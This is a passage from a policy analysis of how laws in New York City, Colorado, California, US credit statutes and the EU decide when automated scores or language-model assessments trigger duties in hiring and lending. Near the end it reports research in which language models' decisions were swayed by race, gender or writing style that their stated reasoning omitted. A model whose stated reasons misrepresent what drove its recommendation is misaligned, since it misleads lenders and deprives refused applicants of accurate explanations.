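| The employer is still looking for an auditor | enforcement, or a shortage of auditors |
| The employer has an audit and keeps it private | enforcement |
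| The employer notifies applicants by email or post | none |
| The employer has published in a place that is hard to find | enforcement |

Only the third reason involves the trigger, but it may account for many of the cases. Some evidence for this is that 23 employers said the law did not apply to them, though nobody checked their answers and some may have had no tool. Better evidence comes from *Auditing Work*, for which Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in 2023. Several said the law left too much open about which systems it covered, and one said the definition "creates huge loopholes". Auditors earn more under a broad law, so they are not neutral, but they had seen clients decide whether to pay for an audit, which outside researchers had not.

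The interviewees mostly blamed "substantially assist" rather than the phrase about output. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the second draft. Civil society groups often wanted "substantially assist" removed because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while companies wanted to keep it. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies thought their tools were exempt. The removal of "or modify" is consistent with this conclusion, but companies did not win every point, since the technique clause was broader in the final rule than in the drafts.

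In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

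Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies posted the results. The comparison of one with 17 is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but it shows almost nothing about the trigger, because companies that published audits had in effect accepted that the law might cover them.

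Telling the two failures apart would require examining companies that have published nothing, finding out what software they use, and asking recruiters how they treat its output. DCWP could have done some of this. Wright and colleagues thought it had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that DCWP did not consistently use another city office's technical help when deciding whether tools were covered.

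DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which leaves little evidence either way. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of tools more. It declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

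The vaguest part of the trigger is also the hardest to enforce. An inspector can see whether a tool issues a score by looking at its screen, but has to reconstruct a manager's reasoning to learn whether the score outweighed the interview. An employer that says it only glances at the score is therefore hard to contradict.

The city has since put more effort into enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger DCWP budget, a new division for research and analytics, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the hiring rule as adopted and effective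 from July 2023. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### "Simplified output" in other laws

Legislators elsewhere have copied the phrase "simplified output", but not always the audit requirement it served. California's AB 302, a 2023 law, ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. Its definition repeats most of New York City's, including the reference to a score, classification or recommendation and the exemption for tools such as firewalls and calculators. It leaves out "substantially", so it covers systems whose output merely assists a human decision, if they materially affect people. SB 7, a California bill on automated decisions about workers, used much the same definition, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

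New York State Senate bill S7623 of 2023, which covered electronic monitoring at work as well as hiring tools, kept the city law's phrase "simplified output" and its yearly bias audit, and added rankings to the examples of such output. The state's LOADinG Act of 2024, on automated decisions by state agencies, does not use the phrase. Its list of outputs includes conclusions, projections and assumptions, so it covers prose more easily.

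The borrowed wording makes less sense in the two California measures, which left out the audit. An agency can list a system in an inventory, and an employer can tell workers about it, whether it produces scores or paragraphs, because neither duty requires calculating a median. The word "including" may leave the list of examples open, but "simplified" still limits which outputs count, and a court would have to decide how short or plain a text must be.

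Two newer state laws depend less on the form of the output. Illinois's rules on AI in employment, in force since January 2026, expressly include generative AI. Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in October 2027, derives partly from New York City's law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. But it covers any technology that processes personal data and produces output that is a "substantial factor" used to materially influence an employment decision. It requires written notices but not a bias audit. Employers in Connecticut won't be able to avoid the law by arguing that a paragraph is not simplified output, but they can still argue that the paragraph was not a substantial factor.

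## How much an output must influence a decision

Connecticut's "substantial factor" and New York City's "substantially assist" are influence tests, which set how much an output must affect a decision before a law's duties apply. Laws on automated decisions usually have one because a list of outputs alone would cover too much. For example, a mapping program that calculates how far a job applicant lives from the office produces information about a person, and a hiring manager may glance at it. Few legislators want to regulate the program for that alone, but they might if the manager rejected applicants because of the distance.

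Colorado depends on its influence test more than most, because its list of outputs has almost no limit. Governor Polis signed the state's new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a law on AI that never took effect. The 2024 law covered AI systems that made, or were "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing or health care. The new law keeps that idea but no longer requires the system to be AI.

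### Colorado's definition

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) governs automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that computes an output from personal data for people to use in making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. The statute lists scores, rankings, classifications, predictions, recommendations and "other information" as outputs, so a vendor can't avoid it by arguing that its product issues no scores. Littler, an employment law firm, points out that the definition requires no inference, so it covers many tools that employers used long before the recent growth of AI. A lender's points card would qualify if a computer added up the points, whether a statistician or a loan officer had chosen them.

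The law exempts calculators, databases and spell-checkers by name, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models. The spreadsheet exception depends partly on the technique used, although the rest of the law applies regardless of technique. The law also exempts some summarising tools and routine scheduling.

Duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which is ADMT that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Two conditions must both hold:

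- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, which means that it is more than a trivial one.
- The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The first condition concerns the output's weight and the second its effect, and an output can have weight without having an effect. For example, a manager might give a score real weight when rejecting an applicant who would have been rejected anyway for lacking a compulsory licence. The second condition is ambiguous because changing how someone makes a decision is different from changing the result. A low score might lead a manager to skim a file that she would otherwise have read closely, but she might have rejected the applicant either way. If the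 law required proof that the result would have been different, the state could rarely provide it for a single decision.

A company that uses covered ADMT must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. These duties can apply to output of any form.

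### Two proposed standards

In August 2026 the state's Department of Law, which the Attorney General runs, proposed two readings of "materially influence" and asked the public which to adopt. Under both readings in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), certain outputs carry a presumption of material influence, which the company can rebut with evidence. The output must constrain the options, set a threshold, or produce a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or "other inference". The presumption applies if the output:

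- concerns the individual whom the decision is about,
- reaches the decision-maker before or during the decision, or determines what other data the decision-maker gets to see, and
- is consistent with the outcome.

The form of the output therefore matters again at this stage. The Department defined an "other inference" as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion, so a note that an applicant is "likely to be late" would trigger the presumption. The applicant's distance from the office in miles is "other information". The mapping program that calculates it can therefore be ADMT, but the distance triggers the presumption only if the employer uses it as a threshold or to narrow the options.

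The presumption also addresses a weakness in New York City's law, which is that only the employer knows how much weight a manager gave a score. In Colorado, the state would need to show only that the manager saw a score and that the decision matched it. Hiring software can log both facts. The employer would then have to produce evidence about the manager's reasoning.

The two standards differ over what makes a factor trivial and over how a company can rebut the presumption.

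| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | its impact is only trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
| Effect of weightier factors | they do not by themselves make the output de minimis | they may do so if they played a significantly larger role |
| What to consider | whether the decision-maker saw the output first; whether the decision agrees with it; whether she saw the primary evidence; whether her judgment was independent | whether she analysed other information; whether the output played a significantly smaller role; whether the other information fits the outcome; whether she had the knowledge and authority to decide on it |
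| Evidence for a rebuttal | a judgment recorded before the output was available; proof that she never viewed the output; a decision that contradicts it; a documented and consistently applied cut-off; other persuasive evidence of independence | an independent review of substantial other information that fits the outcome, by someone with the knowledge and authority to decide on it |

Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the law that SB 26-189 repealed, although the new statute does not use it. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, companies would find it easier to escape the law under Standard 2, which is true in most but not all cases.

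### A score of 62

Suppose a tool gives a job applicant a score of 62, and its vendor advises interviewing people who score 70 or more. The hiring manager has hired for the team for years and is free to ignore the score. She sees it and then reads the file, which contains a poor work sample and a lukewarm reference, and she rejects the applicant.

The presumption applies under both standards, because the score is about this applicant, the manager saw it before deciding, and it is consistent with a rejection. Under Standard 1, the employer would probably fail to rebut the presumption. The manager did see the primary evidence, but she saw the score first and her decision matched it. Showing that the work sample mattered more would not be enough, because an output can have more than a trivial influence without being the main factor. The employer would need other persuasive evidence that the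 score of 62 did not affect how she read the file, and such evidence may not exist.

The employer would probably succeed under Standard 2 because the manager reviewed substantial information besides the score, that information supported a rejection, and she had the authority and experience to decide based on it. The employer would still have to argue that the file played a significantly larger role than the score, but it could use the file as evidence. So the employer would probably have to explain the tool's role in this rejection under Standard 1 but not under Standard 2.

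Small changes to the facts give other results.

| Change to the case | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | probably covered | probably not covered |
| She reads only the score | covered | covered |
| She records a decision to reject before the score is available | probably not covered | probably not covered |
| The file is strong and she rejects the applicant anyway | probably covered | probably covered, because the file does not fit the outcome |
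| She is a trainee who may not depart from the score | covered | covered |
| She rejects everyone without a licence, and this applicant has none | probably not covered | unclear |

The last row is the exception to Byte Back's view. Standard 1 expressly allows a documented cut-off as a rebuttal, and the Department gave a minimum grade average as an example. Standard 2 requires a review of "substantial information", so a glance at a licence may not qualify.

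An employer trying to stay outside the law would also adopt different practices under each standard. Under Standard 1, it would have managers write down a view before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, managers could see the score first, but the employer would have them read the file and keep proof that they had done so.

### What Colorado adopted

The Department's revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft also accepted consistently applied cut-offs as a rebuttal, which settles the licence case. Crenshaw still objected to the presumption because it depended on whether the output was "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons would trigger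 it, so Crenshaw argued that the rule confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy.

A manager can often agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Suppose each judges 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the manager ignores every score. A presumption of influence based on agreement would wrongly apply to all of those decisions, and a more accurate tool would make the problem worse. But a mistake would do limited harm, because the presumption settles only whether the tool is covered. An employer that failed to rebut it would owe the applicant notices and an explanation, but would not have been found to discriminate.

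At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply and raised possible conflicts with existing laws, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules. The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), the presumption now applies to a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that the company reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". The conditions Staney quotes do not require the decision to agree with the output. A decision that contradicts the output is instead listed as evidence for rebutting the presumption.

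If that is the whole test, Crenshaw's objection succeeded in a way the Chamber may not welcome, because removing a condition widened the presumption. Under the August wording, a manager who rejected an applicant with a score of 95 would not have triggered the presumption, since the outcome did not match the score. Under the adopted wording, the presumption applies, and the employer has to point to that mismatch to rebut it.

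The rest of the rebuttal resembles Standard 2. The employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority and expertise to do so. The decision-maker must also have "had the time reasonably necessary", which neither August standard required. In one of the rules' examples, which is close to the case of the 62, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer has no rebuttal if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

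The law therefore probably does not cover the manager who read the file, provided that her employer can prove she read it. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, doubts that many employers could prove this, because hiring teams have measured how fast recruiters decide but not how they reach their decisions.

As of early December, the rules had been adopted but were not final. A court order has also suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI.

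### New York, Colorado and California in order

California's rules on ADMT, made under the state's privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business crosses this line when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who:

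- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's test does not measure how heavily a decision relies on the output. If a manager reads every file and then follows the score 99 times out of 100, that review may still count as human involvement, which takes the tool outside the rules. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cited California's wording as a model when it asked Colorado to raise its own threshold, which it called "significantly lower".

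The tests below run from the easiest for an output to meet to the hardest.

| Test | When the output counts | The manager who sees 62 and reads the file |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Standard 1 (not adopted) | its effect is more than trivial | probably covered |
| Colorado, as adopted | someone reviews it and the employer cannot rebut the presumption | covered unless the employer can prove the review |
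| New York City | the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion | covered only if the score outweighed everything in the file |
| California | no human is involved in the sense above | not covered |

The order holds for tools that advise a person, but New York and California can switch places when no person takes part. For example, an employer might combine a machine-learning score, weighted at 45%, with a typing test, weighted at 55%, and automatically reject everyone below a fixed mark. New York City's standard does not cover the machine-learning score, because the typing test outweighs it. California's standard covers the system, because nobody reviews the result.

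The ranking also does not measure how many companies each law covers. California's rules apply only to businesses that are above a certain size or that hold or sell large amounts of personal data. Colorado's law has no such minimum and includes nonprofits.

### Whether a human reviewer breaks the influence

California's test, and to a lesser degree Colorado's rebuttal, rests on the assumption that a person who has the relevant information and the power to disagree will reach an independent judgment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested something close to this assumption by having 528 people screen job applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The participants saw résumés of controlled quality, with names and affinity-group memberships that suggested whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some also saw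 recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had set to favour a particular race to varying degrees or to favour none.

Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI, or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, in up to 90% of cases, although they could see the résumés and were free to choose differently. A reviewer who did the same at a real employer could satisfy most of California's conditions for human involvement, even though the software's racial preference had passed into the decision.

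Participants could also be swayed when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. This is a problem for New York City's test, because a manager may honestly report that a score counted for little and be wrong. Taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening helped somewhat, making participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

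The 90% figure is probably higher than most employers would see. The researchers matched the candidates so that race was the main difference between them, and a recommendation has most influence when little else separates two people. A biased tool would be less likely to get a plainly unqualified applicant past a reviewer. The participants were also not choosing their own future colleagues, and Colorado's rules require a reviewer with expertise.

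Expertise reduces the influence of an AI suggestion but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists could examine each mammogram themselves and were free to reject the suggestion. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from about 82% to 46%.

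Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested a task closer to hiring. It had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 résumés with the help of AI of randomly assigned quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Colorado's condition about having enough time addresses only part of this problem, because a recruiter who trusts the tool may not use the time.

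On this evidence, Standard 1 called for a better kind of proof. The score cannot have influenced a judgment that a manager recorded before it was available, but it may have influenced one she formed after seeing it, however carefully she read the file. An employer could also measure the influence by hiding the scores from managers for a random tenth of applicants. If managers agreed with the tool on 82% of applicants when they could not see its scores and 95% when they could, then showing the scores raised agreement by 13 percentage points. But that figure would describe the hiring process as a whole, and Colorado's test has to be applied to one applicant at a time.

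## Credit scores, credit reports and reasons for refusal

American credit law has largely operated without influence tests since the 1970s. A lender that turns down an applicant must give its reasons, whether it relied on a score, a loan officer or a chatbot. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs the information about people that lenders and employers buy from others. Some triggers in these two statutes depend on the form of an output or the technique behind it, while others depend on who supplied the information or what happened to the applicant.

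### Credit scores and consumer reports

Credit bureaus collect records of how people borrow and repay, and sell them as credit reports. *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (Cooper, 2023) explains that a credit score is a number computed from one or more of those reports to predict financial behaviour. The FCRA similarly defines it as a numerical value or category derived from a statistical tool or modelling system and used by lenders to predict behaviour such as default. The definition excludes ratings from automated mortgage systems that also consider factors such as the size of the down payment.

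These disclosure duties apply only to credit scores, and they are limited. A credit bureau must tell people who ask what their score is, the range of possible scores and which factors lowered theirs most. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must disclose any score it used. The duties don't cover a written paragraph about a borrower, because it is not a credit score, but such a paragraph also has no range to disclose.

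The FCRA's heavier duties depend on the term "consumer report". The U.S. Code's *§ 1681a. Definitions; rules of construction* defines it as "any written, oral, or other communication of any information" that comes from a consumer reporting agency and bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The communication must also be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or a few other things.

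The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) defines a consumer report to include reports in any form because those that worried Congress were often prose. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the bill, described a company whose files on 45 million people covered their drinking, adultery and "general reputation", based largely on conversations with neighbours. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), two job applicants, recount this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. The FCRA has covered written judgments about people from the start, whereas New York City's hiring law leaves it unclear whether such judgments count as output.

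The definition covers only communications from a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to third parties. A bank that writes a paragraph about its own applicant, for its own use, is not such an agency. The statute also exempts information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the person, such as a shop's record of whether a customer paid on time.

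### The duty to give reasons

Under ECOA, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, withdraws it or worsens the terms of an existing account. The lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, who is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. Those reasons must be the ones that actually counted in the decision, and under Regulation B a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

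A lender that uses a points card can calculate its reasons for refusal. One method that the regulation's official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the lender described earlier sets its pass mark at 600 and refuses the applicant who scored 590. She lost 13 points for a late payment and gained 3 for her income. If people who only just passed received an average of 4 points for late payments and 1 for income, she is 17 points below them on the first factor and 2 above them on the second. The lender should therefore give the late payment as its reason and not mention her income.

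A language model that reads the same file and recommends a refusal has no points to compare. It will give reasons if asked, but they may not be what produced the recommendation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender must give accurate reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to explain. It added in a 2023 circular that ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form is not enough if the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped might have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

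The circulars only interpret the law. The bureau issued a similar circular in 2024 on scores for job applicants, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the rescission did not change the statute. Likewise, the duty to explain a refusal of credit does not depend on the circulars, because it is written into both ECOA and Regulation B.

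Regulation B does have a rule that depends on the lender's technique, but it grants a permission instead of imposing a burden. The Federal Reserve distinguishes "judgmental" systems, where a person makes the credit decision, from credit-scoring systems, where a statistical model does, and notes that both can use similar information. Lenders using either kind must give reasons for refusing credit. But only a lender with a system that it has built and validated statistically on past applicants may give points for age, and it may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. The regression card from earlier could qualify, but the loan officer's hand-written card could not. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't qualify either, because nobody developed it to evaluate borrowers.

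| Trigger in US credit law | What follows | A paragraph about an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| a number or category from a statistical tool that predicts credit behaviour | disclosure of the score and the main factors behind it | not covered |
| a communication from a consumer reporting agency for use in deciding eligibility | duties of accuracy, access, correction and notice | covered if such an agency supplied it |
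| a scoring system built and validated on past applicants | permission to score age | no permission |
| a refusal or worse terms on an existing account | specific reasons | reasons owed whatever the lender used |

A lender's refusal triggers the duty to give reasons, so the duty applies whether the system produces a score, writes a paragraph or acts as an agent that closes the file. The applicant also knows about the refusal, but would not know about a tool working in the background. Colorado's new law lets lenders use these notices to meet some of its requirements.

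### When a score is itself the decision

An American lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must tell them that the credit bureau did not make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice came close to the opposite view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (C-634/21).

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

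The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not exercise their rights against either company, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score was produced. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

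"Draws strongly" is an influence test, but it can be met with quite different evidence from what Colorado asks for. Colorado's rules concern what one manager did with one applicant's file, while the German court's finding concerned what banks usually do with low scores. An outsider can establish the banks' usual practice from records, without reconstructing anyone's reasoning. Where the test is met, the bureau needs a legal ground for automated decisions, such as the person's explicit consent, and must normally also let people contest the result and have a human review it.

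The judgment refers to a "probability value", so it does not settle whether a written assessment could also be a decision. The Court's reasoning would, however, apply to a written paragraph that banks almost always follow. Technique matters less here than under the AI Act, because the test under Article 22 is only whether the processing is automated. A computer that adds up the points on the hand-written card processes data automatically, even if the card is too simple to count as AI.

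A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), dealt with what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

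Such an explanation is easy to produce for the applicant with 590 points. Without the late payment, she would have scored 600 + 8 + 3 = 611 and passed. This tells her more than an American notice, which would list the late payment without saying whether it made the difference. The same approach works on a language model. Because the model's answers vary, a lender can run it many times with the late payment in the file and many times without it. If it recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the late payment and 20 of 100 without it, the late payment mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

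The AI Act adds duties that depend on how a system is used. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness "or establish their credit score", with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The reference to evaluating creditworthiness covers a model that writes its assessment in paragraphs. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

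### Job applicants and the Eightfold case

If a consumer report can take any form, an AI assessment of a job applicant might be one. Kistler and Bhaumik made this argument in a lawsuit filed on 20 January 2026 against Eightfold, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web links that contained Eightfold's name. PayPal did not interview her for either.

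The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the procedures that the FCRA requires, so they do not have to show that the software is biased. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a chance to dispute errors. A consumer reporting agency may supply the report only after the employer certifies that it follows these steps.

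According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's own publications, the software works in three stages. First, a language model converts the applicant's profile and the job description into a form that lets the software match similar texts even when the job titles differ. The software then calculates features such as overlap in skills, career progression and resemblance to high-performing employees. Finally, another model combines these features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. That model was trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

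The score has only 11 possible values, but the plaintiffs say the report behind it contains much more information. Eightfold's privacy policy mentions inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

Eightfold replies that it is a software company. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use. It also says that its data come from its customers and from candidates who share them intentionally. The plaintiffs allege that it also collects data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and that it tracks people's location and online activity.

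Much depends on which account is right. Eightfold resembles a company that sells spreadsheets if it only applies a formula to a résumé the employer already has, but it resembles the businesses Proxmire described if it adds facts from elsewhere. Training is the harder issue, because a model can use patterns learned from millions of other people's careers without adding any facts about Kistler. The CFPB's withdrawn 2024 circular said that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to make a company a consumer reporting agency. A court could still agree, but it could not cite the circular as the bureau's current view.

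TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs want a court to use a decades-old law to settle a matter for legislators. The statute's age is a weak objection, because Congress wrote it in technology-neutral terms and was already worried about computerised files in 1970. A more troubling problem is that a broad reading could turn many ordinary software vendors into credit bureaus, with duties they never planned for.

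The case moved to a federal court in California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion on 4 August 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green, she had not ruled by about the start of September. If she denies the motion, the lawsuit will continue, but the plaintiffs will still have to prove their account of the data. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants with one such violation each could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. Wilfulness would be difficult to prove while the law is so unsettled.

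If the plaintiffs ultimately win, the result would matter at least as much for prose as for scores. A vendor could not avoid the definition by replacing a Match Score of 2.5 with "solid engineer, but probably too junior", because the definition covers any communication. The sentence may fit the definition better than the score does, since it is plainly about personal characteristics, whereas Eightfold describes its score as measuring the match between a candidate and a particular job.

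Applicants might have a stronger right to see a written assessment than a score. People can ask a consumer reporting agency for everything in their file, but under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681g* the agency does not have to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". It would have to disclose a written assessment unless a court decided that this was also a predictor. The exception does not affect the employer's separate duty to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them.

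A written assessment of an applicant would be harder to correct than to read. The FCRA's dispute procedure is better suited to the facts used in an assessment than to the opinion it reaches. If a report gives the wrong job title, the applicant can prove the error, and the agency must then fix it. But an applicant who is described as an introvert has no document that would prove the description wrong.

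The ruling would also leave a large gap. An employer that pastes a résumé into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a paragraph about the applicant is not a consumer reporting agency, because it is not supplying a report to a third party. The chatbot's developer probably isn't one either, because it is not in business to supply such reports. The same paragraph could affect the applicant in the same way, but the applicant would have none of these rights, because they depend on who communicates the information.

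### Language models that recommend loan decisions

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo makes lending decisions. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, using three different credit scores and describing the applicant as either Black or white. They then asked the model whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate.

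The model recommended approval more often for white applicants than for otherwise identical Black applicants. The gap was widest at the lowest credit score, 640, where it approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Adding an instruction to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60%.

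Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures do not describe current systems. The experiment also stated each applicant's race, which a lender would have no reason to do. A real file is more likely to contain hints, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a style of writing.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for features that influence a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its written reasoning. Their automated method proposes a feature, edits applications so that only that feature changes, and checks whether the decisions shift and whether the model cites the feature. They tested six models on hiring, university admissions and loan approval. Across the three tasks, they found such effects from features including proficiency in English, formality of writing, race and gender.

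A lender that copies a model's stated reasons into its refusal letters can break Regulation B with a letter that looks normal, for example by citing low income when an informal writing style tipped the recommendation. One solution is to have the language model only extract facts from documents and leave the decision to a points card, whose reasons the lender can calculate. Another is to rerun each refused application with the supposed reason removed and check whether the result changes.

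Federal law now provides less protection against unintended disparities. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule stating that ECOA does not authorise claims based on disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years. The bureau had proposed the rule in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the rule.

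A lender would still risk a claim of intentional discrimination if it told a model each applicant's race and followed the model's advice. It would face much less risk from the CFPB if its model marked people down for informal English, unless it intended that result. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, so some applicants may learn from a refusal letter about practices that a regulator no longer looks for.

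### People who are never refused

A duty to give reasons that applies only when someone is refused misses people who never apply. Suppose a lender's marketing model chooses 10,000 people out of 50,000 to see an advertisement for a cheap loan. A thousand of them apply, and the lender refuses 200. Those 200 receive reasons, but the 40,000 people who never saw the advertisement do not, and most of them will not know that the loan existed. The marketing model may have affected more people than the model that judged the applications, but its choices do not trigger the duty because they are not refusals.

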